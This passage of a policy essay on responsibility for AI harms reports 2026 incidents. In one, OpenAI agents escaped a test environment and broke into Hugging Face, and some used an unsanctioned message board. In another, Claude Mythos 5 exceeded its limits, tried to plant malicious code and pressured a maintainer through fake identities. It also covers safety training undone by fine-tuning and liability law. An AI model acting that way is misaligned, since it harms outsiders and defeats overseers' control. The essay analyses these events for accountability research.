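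Frontier models are general tools, so a developer has a better excuse than a face recognition vendor for failing to predict a particular use. But the excuse is weak for hacking. Developers test whether their models can break into computers because they expect some people to use them for that.

Testing agents is also riskier than testing face recognition systems. Running a face recognition benchmark could intrude on the privacy of the people in the photographs, but it could not get anyone arrested. An agent with internet access can harm someone unconnected to the test while the test is running.

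### OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without help, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing, KQED reported. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had not known that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

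OpenAI controlled almost everything that mattered, since it had trained the models, designed the environment and run the test. In its 21 July announcement, quoted by Cyber Daily, OpenAI said that the models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation", meaning they were less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

OpenAI also had warnings, and its August technical report lists two from before the incident. In May, agents used part of the company's systems in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised the same system and caused an outage. The later escape depended on a separate flaw that nobody had known about, but OpenAI had reason to know that its agents tended to go beyond their limits. By Thompson's standard, that was enough to require closer monitoring or a pause.

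OpenAI said little about the harm at first. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's detailed account with that of OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the hack. OpenAI's full 37-page report followed on 26 August. OpenAI also said that the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data, since Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five datasets belonging to Hugging Face customers.

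On the same day METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a 91-page investigation it had carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say that they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and that OpenAI had set the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July.

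That scope seriously limits any attempt to assign responsibility. The investigators could study what the agents did and why, but the warnings of May and early July fell outside the period, as did OpenAI's announcement on the 21st. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's own account of how its staff interpreted those warnings. According to The Decoder, METR had called for a broader approach, in which AI companies would log such incidents and investigate the root causes of the worst ones, ideally through independent researchers.

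### California's suit and OpenAI's answer

State officials had more power to demand documents. In August a coalition of 15 states asked OpenAI for more transparency, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, 2026). California served an investigative subpoena on 30 September, and on 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

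Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. He relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with a community's shared rights. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

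The complaint's most damaging allegation is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). No court has ruled on this, and its weight depends largely on how serious the undisclosed incidents were. If the figures are right, OpenAI knew much more about the danger than Hugging Face or any other potential victim could have.

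The fines would be small for OpenAI. The law allows $2,500 per violation by each defendant, so if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. A court could count differently, for example by the number of people misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and seeks court orders requiring it to change its practices. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams suggests that enforceable orders could matter more than the money.

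Unlike the lawsuits over wrongful arrests, California's suit targets the developer. OpenAI was running its own agents, so there was no customer to blame.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also said that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and was willing to work on industry-wide standards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

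Pusateri is right that other companies have had similar incidents. That is a good reason to apply the same rules to all of them, but it is a poor defence of OpenAI's conduct. Thompson rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same, and each lab should guard against a danger that every lab recognises. Pusateri's point would be stronger if OpenAI had learned of the problem only from the break-in, but its agents had already caused an outage.

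### Mythos 5 and the UK AI Security Institute

In the second incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was examining the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

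AISI had designed the test and switched on internet access. It had also disabled the developers' filters against hacking, as its arrangement with them allowed. Anthropic had trained the model and supplied it for testing.

The institute published its account within a week of discovering the problem. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) is frank about several mistakes:

- It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.
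- It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. General security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, although the unsanctioned actions had begun on the 25th.
- In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits.
- It had not told the agents to avoid attacking outsiders, because it had been unclear that models with *alignment training*, which is meant to make them behave as intended, needed telling.

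The last of these is a form of deferral, because the institute relied on Anthropic's training to keep the agent within bounds. Anthropic also relied on the institute. In late August, Anthropic admitted that its work on containing and monitoring agents had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Each organisation relied on a safeguard the other had not secured. Like the arrest of Angela Lipps, this resembles the bystander experiment.

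The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the agents' open internet access and disabled filters. He was judging in hindsight, and the institute says that such settings were common practice. But OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, four days before Mythos 5's first unsanctioned action. The agents in that break-in had needed to escape from an isolated environment, whereas the institute's agents already had internet access. The institute's job is to find dangerous behaviour, and by then it had good reason to check its own tests.

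Its report also describes the incident as the kind of behaviour it exists to find "in a controlled evaluation". The evaluation did find that behaviour, but it was not well controlled. A volunteer maintainer who had never agreed to take part provided the decisive check.

### How much to attribute to the model

Anthropic's first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), called for "a broader conversation" about testing agents safely, which left the matter to the field in general. Four weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the company's models: a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task, and "motivated reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on.

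The same document covers three other incidents, in which Claude models reached real computer systems because an evaluation partner left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic said its internal security had not contributed to these incidents. That may be true of its own computers, but Anthropic had let the partner run models without the usual safeguards and relied mainly on the partner's settings to contain them.

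Anthropic and the institute published separate investigations of the Mythos 5 incident on 23 October, after sharing their findings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. The assessment does not use this to excuse the model. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

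The institute's researchers mostly examined the model's role. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 attempts. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

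These results implicate both organisations. The model ignored evidence that should have stopped it, which is a failure of Anthropic's training. But an explicit instruction prevented most of the attacks in the simulation, and the institute gave none in the real test. The comparison is imperfect because evaluators would normally put such an instruction in the task itself, where the model might respond differently.

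The original test also suggests that the choice of model mattered. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models took none in 44 runs. All of the models had internet access, so the institute's settings cannot fully explain the unsanctioned actions, although the faulty prompts may not have affected every model equally.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. They could not confirm this because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that it had been producing practice tasks faster than it could vet them, and that during a month-long freeze in April it had flagged more than 10% of them for problems. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms. When Anthropic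 deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks, that model behaved worse in simulations than the models it had released. This makes the explanation plausible but does not prove that flawed tasks caused the July incident.

In *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey object to phrases such as "motivated reasoning". They argue that such language implies intent and could mislead people, and they direct attention to the company's training practices instead. Nissenbaum similarly warned against making the computer a scapegoat. "Motivated reasoning" can still be a useful description of what a model does, as long as nobody treats it as an answer to who is responsible. Anthropic mostly avoids this error in its account by also describing faults in its own training.

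Better training would not remove the need for containment. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 simulated scenarios several times each, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, but it also suspected much more often that it was taking an alignment test, so it might behave worse elsewhere. Evaluators run some tests thousands of times. If the runs are independent, a rate of 0.3% gives a 95% chance of at least one attempt in 1,000 runs, by the same formula as for false matches in a large gallery. UK AISI accepts in its October post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

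### Whether "it was an evaluation" replaces "for research only"

OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute all said the safeguards were missing because they were evaluating the models. Microsoft had similarly described MS-Celeb-1M as academic, and the University of Washington had limited MegaFace to research. Calling work evaluation or research provides a respectable reason to relax ordinary precautions, and the law can reinforce it, as the EU AI Act does by exempting research. Neither label protects outsiders such as Hugging Face and the software maintainer, who had no more say in the tests than Flickr users had in MegaFace.

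Removing safeguards for an evaluation is easier to justify than releasing millions of faces was, because testers who leave the filters on cannot learn what a model could do for someone who got past them. But this does not justify also giving the agents unrestricted internet access. The institute says it wanted to match the conditions of a capable human attacker and let agents download tools. It could have allowed downloads from a list of approved sites, and it already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations.

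The strongest argument against the comparison is how the organisations responded afterwards. In face recognition, the label "research only" usually ended discussion of who was responsible. The organisers of Labeled Faces in the Wild took 12 years to add a warning, Microsoft withdrew its dataset without admitting a problem, and neither followed up on what people had done with the data. After the July 2026 incidents, the institute published its mistakes within a week of discovering them, and OpenAI published a technical report just over five weeks after announcing the break-in. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions by the end of August. Outside evaluators now have to isolate agents from the internet by default, check that each task has a solution, state what is out of bounds and monitor every run. Anthropic can enforce these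 conditions by refusing to supply its next model, whereas a research-only licence was hard to enforce once someone had the photographs.

This argument is convincing about the response, although not all of that response was voluntary. Hugging Face had exposed the first incident before OpenAI understood it, and state officials were soon asking questions. The argument doesn't cover the organisations' earlier conduct. Until July, all three had accepted risks to outsiders that they would not have accepted in a product, because they called the work an evaluation. That label had the same effect as "research only", but the organisations running the tests still controlled the models, so they could correct the mistake.

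### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI then gave some outside evaluators much more access than METR's three investigators had in August. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

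OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently. OpenAI agrees on the scope of work with each group, can redact confidential information and can ask them to delay publication.

NIST never had such access to a face recognition vendor's training data or internal discussions. An embedded evaluator may learn whether staff noticed a warning such as the outage of early July, and what they decided to do. This role is close to Thompson's proposal for named overseers.

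The evaluators are less independent than Thompson wanted. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners answer to a regulator, and a bank cannot turn them away. AI companies choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms. In September eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that the UK institute would not get to test Anthropic's newest model before release. A developer has good reason to be careful with an evaluator that recently failed to contain an agent, but withholding a model also removes an independent check on the developer.

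The new arrangements also rely heavily on METR. It investigated the OpenAI incident, has staff inside both companies, and is due to review the institute's handling of Mythos 5. Giving the work to a named organisation with relevant expertise reduces the risk that everyone leaves it to someone else. But METR is a small nonprofit, and the companies, the institute and the public could all assume it has checked things it did not have the time or permission to examine.

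## Laws, contracts and proposals for assigning responsibility in frontier model development

Outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI only because the companies agreed to it, but a legislature can impose duties without a company's agreement. The EU did so in 2024 with its AI Act, which gives different duties to organisations that make a model, those that build on it and those that use it. The US Congress had passed no comparable law by December 2026, so American developers and their customers mostly divided responsibility by contract.

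### How the EU AI Act divides duties

Under the EU AI Act, a *provider* develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market, and a *deployer* uses a system in its work. The Act has separate rules for *general-purpose* models, such as frontier models, and *high-risk* systems, such as face recognition software that police use to identify people.

| Party | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
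|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Keep technical records, inform downstream builders, respect copyright, publish a summary of the training data | In force since August 2025; models already on sale then have until August 2027 |
| Provider of a model with "systemic risk" (presumed above 10^25 training operations) | Also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Same dates |
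| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check data, keep logs, design for human oversight | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 (inside regulated products, from August 2027 to August 2028) |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep logs | Postponed with the provider's duties |

EU negotiators agreed to the postponements in May 2026, in a package called the digital omnibus. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

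Providers must tell downstream builders what a model can and cannot do, which uses the provider allows, how to integrate the model, and the type and source of its training data. This helps with the problem Cobbe and colleagues describe, that a company can often see only a step or two along its supply chain. But the information does not go to people harmed by the finished product.

Once the postponed rules for police apply, officers will be barred from making a decision with legal consequences for someone based solely on a face search of recorded footage. This might not have prevented Robert Williams's wrongful arrest, because the detective also had a line-up and could have denied relying solely on the software match.

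### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Companies often adapt general-purpose models, usually by training them further on their own data. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission proposed treating a company that modifies a model as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

Developers often estimate training computation as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

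- The original training took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 operations.
- The threshold is a third of that, 2.1 × 10^24.
- A company that trains the whole model on another billion tokens uses 4.2 × 10^20 operations, one five-thousandth of the threshold. It would need five trillion tokens to reach it.

If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model. A modifier whose compute exceeds the threshold has a provider's duties only for its own changes.

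Computation is a poor measure of danger, although a threshold based on it is easy to apply and spares small companies. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Someone who did the same to a downloadable model would use far too little computation to reach the threshold. Face datasets had a similar problem. The person who posted a cleaned list of MS-Celeb-1M photographs did little work but posted a permissive licence with it.

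A different rule covers some of these cases. Anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider, however little computing the change took. A company that turned a general image model into a police search tool would take on these duties, which have been postponed until December 2027.

### The exemption for research and testing

The Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for "testing in real world conditions". After the agent incidents of July 2026, lawyers disagreed about what this exemption covers. The Next Web reported in October that some argue it places such tests outside the Act.

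That reading has support in the text, because the Act defines real-world testing narrowly, as trying out a system for its intended purpose to check that it complies with the rules. A hacking test with the safeguards switched off hardly fits that definition, even if an agent with live internet access is operating in the real world.

Other provisions suggest a narrower exemption. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's *development*, a word that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption for testing also ends when a model goes on sale, even if the developer keeps testing it. Exempt work must still comply with other EU law, including data protection rules.

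The case for exempting work inside a laboratory is strong, because developers need to find faults before release. It is much weaker once a test reaches people outside the laboratory. Legislators could resolve this by exempting only work that stays contained. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, which would force it to take a position.

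Someone harmed during a test also needs a way to claim compensation. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped claimants get evidence and prove that a company's fault had caused their loss. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. A revised Product Liability Directive covers software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets a victim claim the full amount from any one of several liable companies. But it compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property or lost data, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

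### What terms of service leave to the user

Contracts reach further than the Act in that nearly every customer has accepted one. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 terms of service and related documents from nine providers of AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. These terms usually give the user whatever rights the provider has in the output and make the user responsible for checking it.

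OpenAI requires users to "evaluate Output for accuracy", and GitHub requires its users to make sure that suggested code doesn't break the law or infringe anyone's rights. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to $100 or what the customer paid, whichever is greater. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains require users to cover the companies' losses from certain claims. OpenAI protects business customers against some claims over output, but not if they disabled or ignored its safety features.

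Asking a programmer to check a few suggested lines before accepting them is sensible, but it is less so when an agent makes hundreds of changes while the programmer does something else. Anthropic's terms already extend to "Actions", including "software manipulation". Treude objects that such contracts treat everything an agent does as the user's own act, however much of it the agent decided. Providers also rarely mention these duties in the product itself, so users may see them only when they open an account, whereas the Michigan State Police printed their warning on the search result.

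The study covers public documents, not the contracts that large customers negotiate, and does not test which clauses a court would enforce. A contract of this kind also cannot bind people who never agreed to it, such as the maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured, who had not agreed to use anything at his own risk.

### Whether open-weight licences keep their restrictions

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can govern their use only through the licence. Some models, such as OpenFace, use the Apache or MIT licences, which allow almost any use. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids certain uses, and anyone who distributes an adapted version has to pass the licence on. The Responsible AI Licences, including the one for the 2022 language model BLOOM, also require adapted models to carry the same restrictions.

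These licences fix a drafting fault in Microsoft's terms for MS-Celeb-1M, which did not specify how they applied to trained models. The restrictions still tend to disappear when people reuse the models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg studied nearly two million models on Hugging Face in 2025 and found that licences drift from restrictive to permissive as people adapt one another's models, often in breach of the original terms. The same year, Jewitt and colleagues traced models into applications on GitHub and found that 35.5% of the moves from model to application dropped restrictive clauses.

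A licensor can also do little about a user it cannot sue. In 2024 researchers with ties to the Chinese army described a military intelligence tool based on Llama, although Meta's policy forbids military use. The DukeMTMC dataset had also reached Chinese military institutions.

The AI Act gives developers a reason to choose open terms, because providers of open-source models without systemic risk do not have to keep the technical records or inform downstream builders. The Commission's guidelines exclude models with research-only or non-commercial licences from this exemption, but allow narrow safety restrictions. As a result, downstream builders may get the least information about open models, which are the hardest to recall.

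### Proposals before the US Congress

The most ambitious American proposal on liability is the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, a draft text on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties and would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

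That rule would fill the gap left by terms of service, because victims would not need a contract with anyone. It would suit an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, where the developer ran the test. The UK institute's test is a harder case, because Anthropic had supplied the model but the institute had switched on internet access. Holding only the developer responsible would make it clear to victims who is liable, but it could give an evaluator or customer too little reason to be careful.

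Other proposals would put the burden elsewhere:

| Proposal | Who would answer | For what |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act (draft, October 2026) | Developers | Harm to third parties, with easier lawsuits |
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Developers, including anyone who substantially modifies a product | Defective design and failure to warn, among other things |
| Trump America AI Act (draft, March 2026) | Developers and deployers | Failing to prevent foreseeable harm |
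| RISE Act (2025) | Professionals who use AI | Errors in their work; developers who disclose enough get protection |

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. The entry on the AI LEAD Act draws on a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, and the entry on the Trump America AI Act draws on Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

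The RISE Act comes closest to the arrangement that failed in Detroit. According to VentureBeat, a developer would keep its legal protection only if it published known failures and kept its documentation up to date within 30 days, while a doctor or lawyer who relied on a faulty answer would stay liable. Better disclosure would help careful professionals, but DataWorks had disclosed that poor photographs might be "unsearchable", and its software still returned candidates for a poor photograph. A vendor with legal protection would have even less reason to change the software.

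Senators have considered going further than damages. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. In September 2026, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* reported a plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The government would then not have to discover a failure first, as California did with its subpoena.

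The SAFE AI Act's delayed start is a problem. The government's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the bill as a floor that states may exceed, so a state could act sooner.

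Bills that spare small companies also risk exempting those that will sell what larger companies won't. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would set duties according to a developer's size. This approach makes sense if danger depends on the enormous cost of training a frontier model. In face recognition, though, Google and Facebook held back from selling a search engine for identifying strangers, while two start-ups, NtechLab and Clearview, went ahead. A size limit would have exempted both start-ups when they began.

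### Duties that follow control and knowledge

Legislators could divide responsibility among several parties instead of choosing one in advance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by Chris Reed and co-authors, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, proposes dividing it by what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The business that uses the AI would remain mainly responsible, but its suppliers would share responsibility.

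Amazon is the clearest case for this approach, because it would have had to enforce the threshold it recommended to police or justify not doing so. Clearview and the suppliers of Detroit's software would have had similar duties. The approach would have done little about FaceNet, because Google could not control what others did with a published method. It also would not have stopped FERET, whose sponsor knew that police would use the results and wanted them to.

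A rule based on what a company should have known is less predictable than a computing threshold, because the company cannot always tell in advance what a court will decide, whereas it can work out whether it has crossed the threshold. Regulators would also need internal records from every party.

Legal duties that depend on what a company knows can give it a reason not to find out. Amazon would not tell Gizmodo whether it tracked the thresholds its customers used, and a company that faced such duties might decide not to track them. A developer could also avoid duties based on control by releasing a model's weights. Thompson's standard closes most of this gap by counting negligent ignorance as a fault, and legislators could treat a release as a use of control. But a university group that publishes a model cannot monitor thousands of downloads, so its duty should cover only the kinds of harm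 it could expect when it released the model.

### Joint liability along the chain

A victim may not know which company in a chain made the decisive mistake. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can claim the full amount from any liable party. That party must then recover the others' shares. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an organisation that campaigns on AI risks, published a model state bill that would apply this rule to everyone in the value chain of a frontier model that caused harm.

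Suppose an AI agent causes $1 million in damage, and a court assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 30% to a company that adapted the model and 10% to the user. The company that adapted the model is bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, the victim gets $700,000. Under joint liability, the victim can collect the full $1 million from the developer.

Williams might then have sued DataWorks and its algorithm suppliers as well as Detroit, if a court had been willing to treat software that accepts a blurred photograph as defective. That prospect would have given vendors a reason to add a quality check, but it would not have helped people who never learned that a face search had led police to them. Another limit is a company's ability to pay. Clearview could not afford the possible damages and gave its victims shares instead. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* separates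 compensating for a harm from stopping, correcting and preventing it, and joint liability guarantees at most compensation.

Small developers have the best objection to full liability. In the example, a user with 10% of the fault could have to pay all the damages if the other two parties had no money. Volunteers who maintain a free software library might face the same risk, and could reasonably stop publishing. Some US states limit full liability to parties with at least half the fault. Legislators could apply the same threshold to AI, but some victims would then not be fully compensated.

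The model bill also stops treating the developer as the manufacturer if a third party has "substantially altered" the model. A developer might argue that training on ten examples was a substantial alteration, while the EU's test would treat the same change as negligible. A rule that depends on alteration needs to measure how the model's behaviour changed rather than how much work the change took.

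Even joint liability requires an identifiable defendant. Nguyen and colleagues examined an incident in which an AI agent run with the free software OpenClaw attacked an open-source maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it. They found that the case met 17 of their 20 conditions for unaccountability. They argue that no effort can produce accountability while such an arrangement lasts, which is a reason to change it, for example by requiring an identifiable operator before an agent can open an account.

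### A named person at each hand-off

Thompson's proposal to name overseers in advance could also apply between organisations. Whenever a dataset, model or search result passed from one to another, a named person at the supplier would sign a short harm analysis, and a named person at the recipient would confirm which checks still had to be done. British financial regulation already makes named senior managers answerable for parts of a firm's work.

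This would have been most useful in the Lipps case. If a form had recorded where the searched photograph came from, Fargo's detectives would have known that West Fargo had not searched the banks' pictures. It might also have revealed before July 2026 that Anthropic and the UK institute were relying on each other. It would have made little difference to Clearview, which did nearly everything itself, and none to the Moscow police, who wanted what NtechLab sold.

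The burden is modest between two companies that already have a contract. An open release has thousands of recipients, so its creator would have to publish one analysis for all of them, as the proposals for dataset stewardship recommend.

A signature can also replace a check. Wiley accepted the Uyghur study's ethics approval although the letter was dated after the paper's submission. Naming a person who has no power could make matters worse by giving the organisation a scapegoat. Microsoft pointed to a former employee when it withdrew MS-Celeb-1M. The named person therefore needs access to the facts and the authority to stop the transfer.

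### Tracing data and models

If every dataset and model carried a record of its sources, a conference or a buyer could see when a new dataset was derived from a withdrawn one. Such a record would have kept Microsoft's terms attached to the cleaned copies of MS-Celeb-1M. It might not have ended their use, because specialists kept working with DukeMTMC after they knew Duke had retracted it.

Clearview shows a drawback of tracing data to its source. It stored a link to the source of every photograph, so its records were better than those of most academic datasets, but those links also made its product so intrusive. Reporters likewise used the account numbers in MegaFace to find the families in the pictures. Access to records of where data came from should be restricted if the data are about people.

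Tracing is also technically difficult. A developer can log what goes into a model, but nobody can reliably trace an output back to its source, because different training data can lead to the same output. Public documents also leave large gaps. More than half of the organisations on the map by Cen and colleagues appear in fewer than three entries.

The paperwork would fall mainly on people who follow the rules, such as students sharing honest experiments, because anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can delete the record. Hugging Face and GitHub could reduce that work by filling in the record automatically when someone adapts a model they host. They could do this only on their own sites, but Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg's findings suggest that much of the licence drift happens there.

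### Staged access

With staged access, a developer first gives a model or dataset to a few vetted users, studies how they use it and then decides whether to admit more. Duke's review board had required something like the first stage, in which researchers would have to request the videos. The University of Washington could have turned down the police forces and camera makers that asked for MegaFace if someone had reviewed their requests.

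Staged release works better for keeping out unknown users than for judging what known ones will do. It would not have prevented the arrests, since a police department is the kind of established customer that passes vetting. Nor would it have prevented Moscow's use of face recognition, which had official approval.

Restricting access takes time and staff, and it works against the reason many researchers publish. MegaFace, for example, was meant to help others keep up with Google and Facebook. If the largest companies decide who may study frontier models, academics could end up further behind than they were in 2015.

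Developers that control who gets access can also exclude their critics. The ACLU could test Rekognition because anyone could open an account, and Amazon would have had little reason to approve the test if asked. Staged access therefore needs to guarantee access for independent auditors chosen by someone other than the developer. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. However, an auditor hired by the developer is less independent than the ACLU was.

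### Where the comparison with face recognition breaks down

Face recognition mostly moved in one direction, from funders and researchers to vendors and then police. Frontier models are developed in a network with loops. Cen and colleagues point out that one company may sell computing, train models and distribute applications, and that users' data can return to improve the model they used. A cloud company can thus be upstream of a developer in one deal and downstream in another. Rules that assign duties to "the provider" or "the deployer" therefore have to identify each by its role in the transaction.

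Frontier models are easier to regulate than face datasets in one way, because a handful of developers control the most capable models and regulators know whom to ask. Regulators never knew who held copies of MS-Celeb-1M.

Agents also remove the safeguard that face recognition companies relied on most, which was human review of the output before anyone acted on it. In each wrongful arrest, a detective had time to check an alibi. Reed et al. distinguish the goal, which the user sets, from the means, which the agent chooses, and an agent may carry out a harmful step before anyone knows it has chosen that step. Without an official to review the output, preventing harm has to depend more on duties placed on the people who train, test and contain the model.

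Finally, much of the harm from face recognition was intended. Moscow's police wanted to find Nikolay Glukhin, and the software probably helped them. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule covers unintended actions, which suits agents that break out of tests, but it would give nobody a claim against the developer of a system that tracked protesters as its customer asked.
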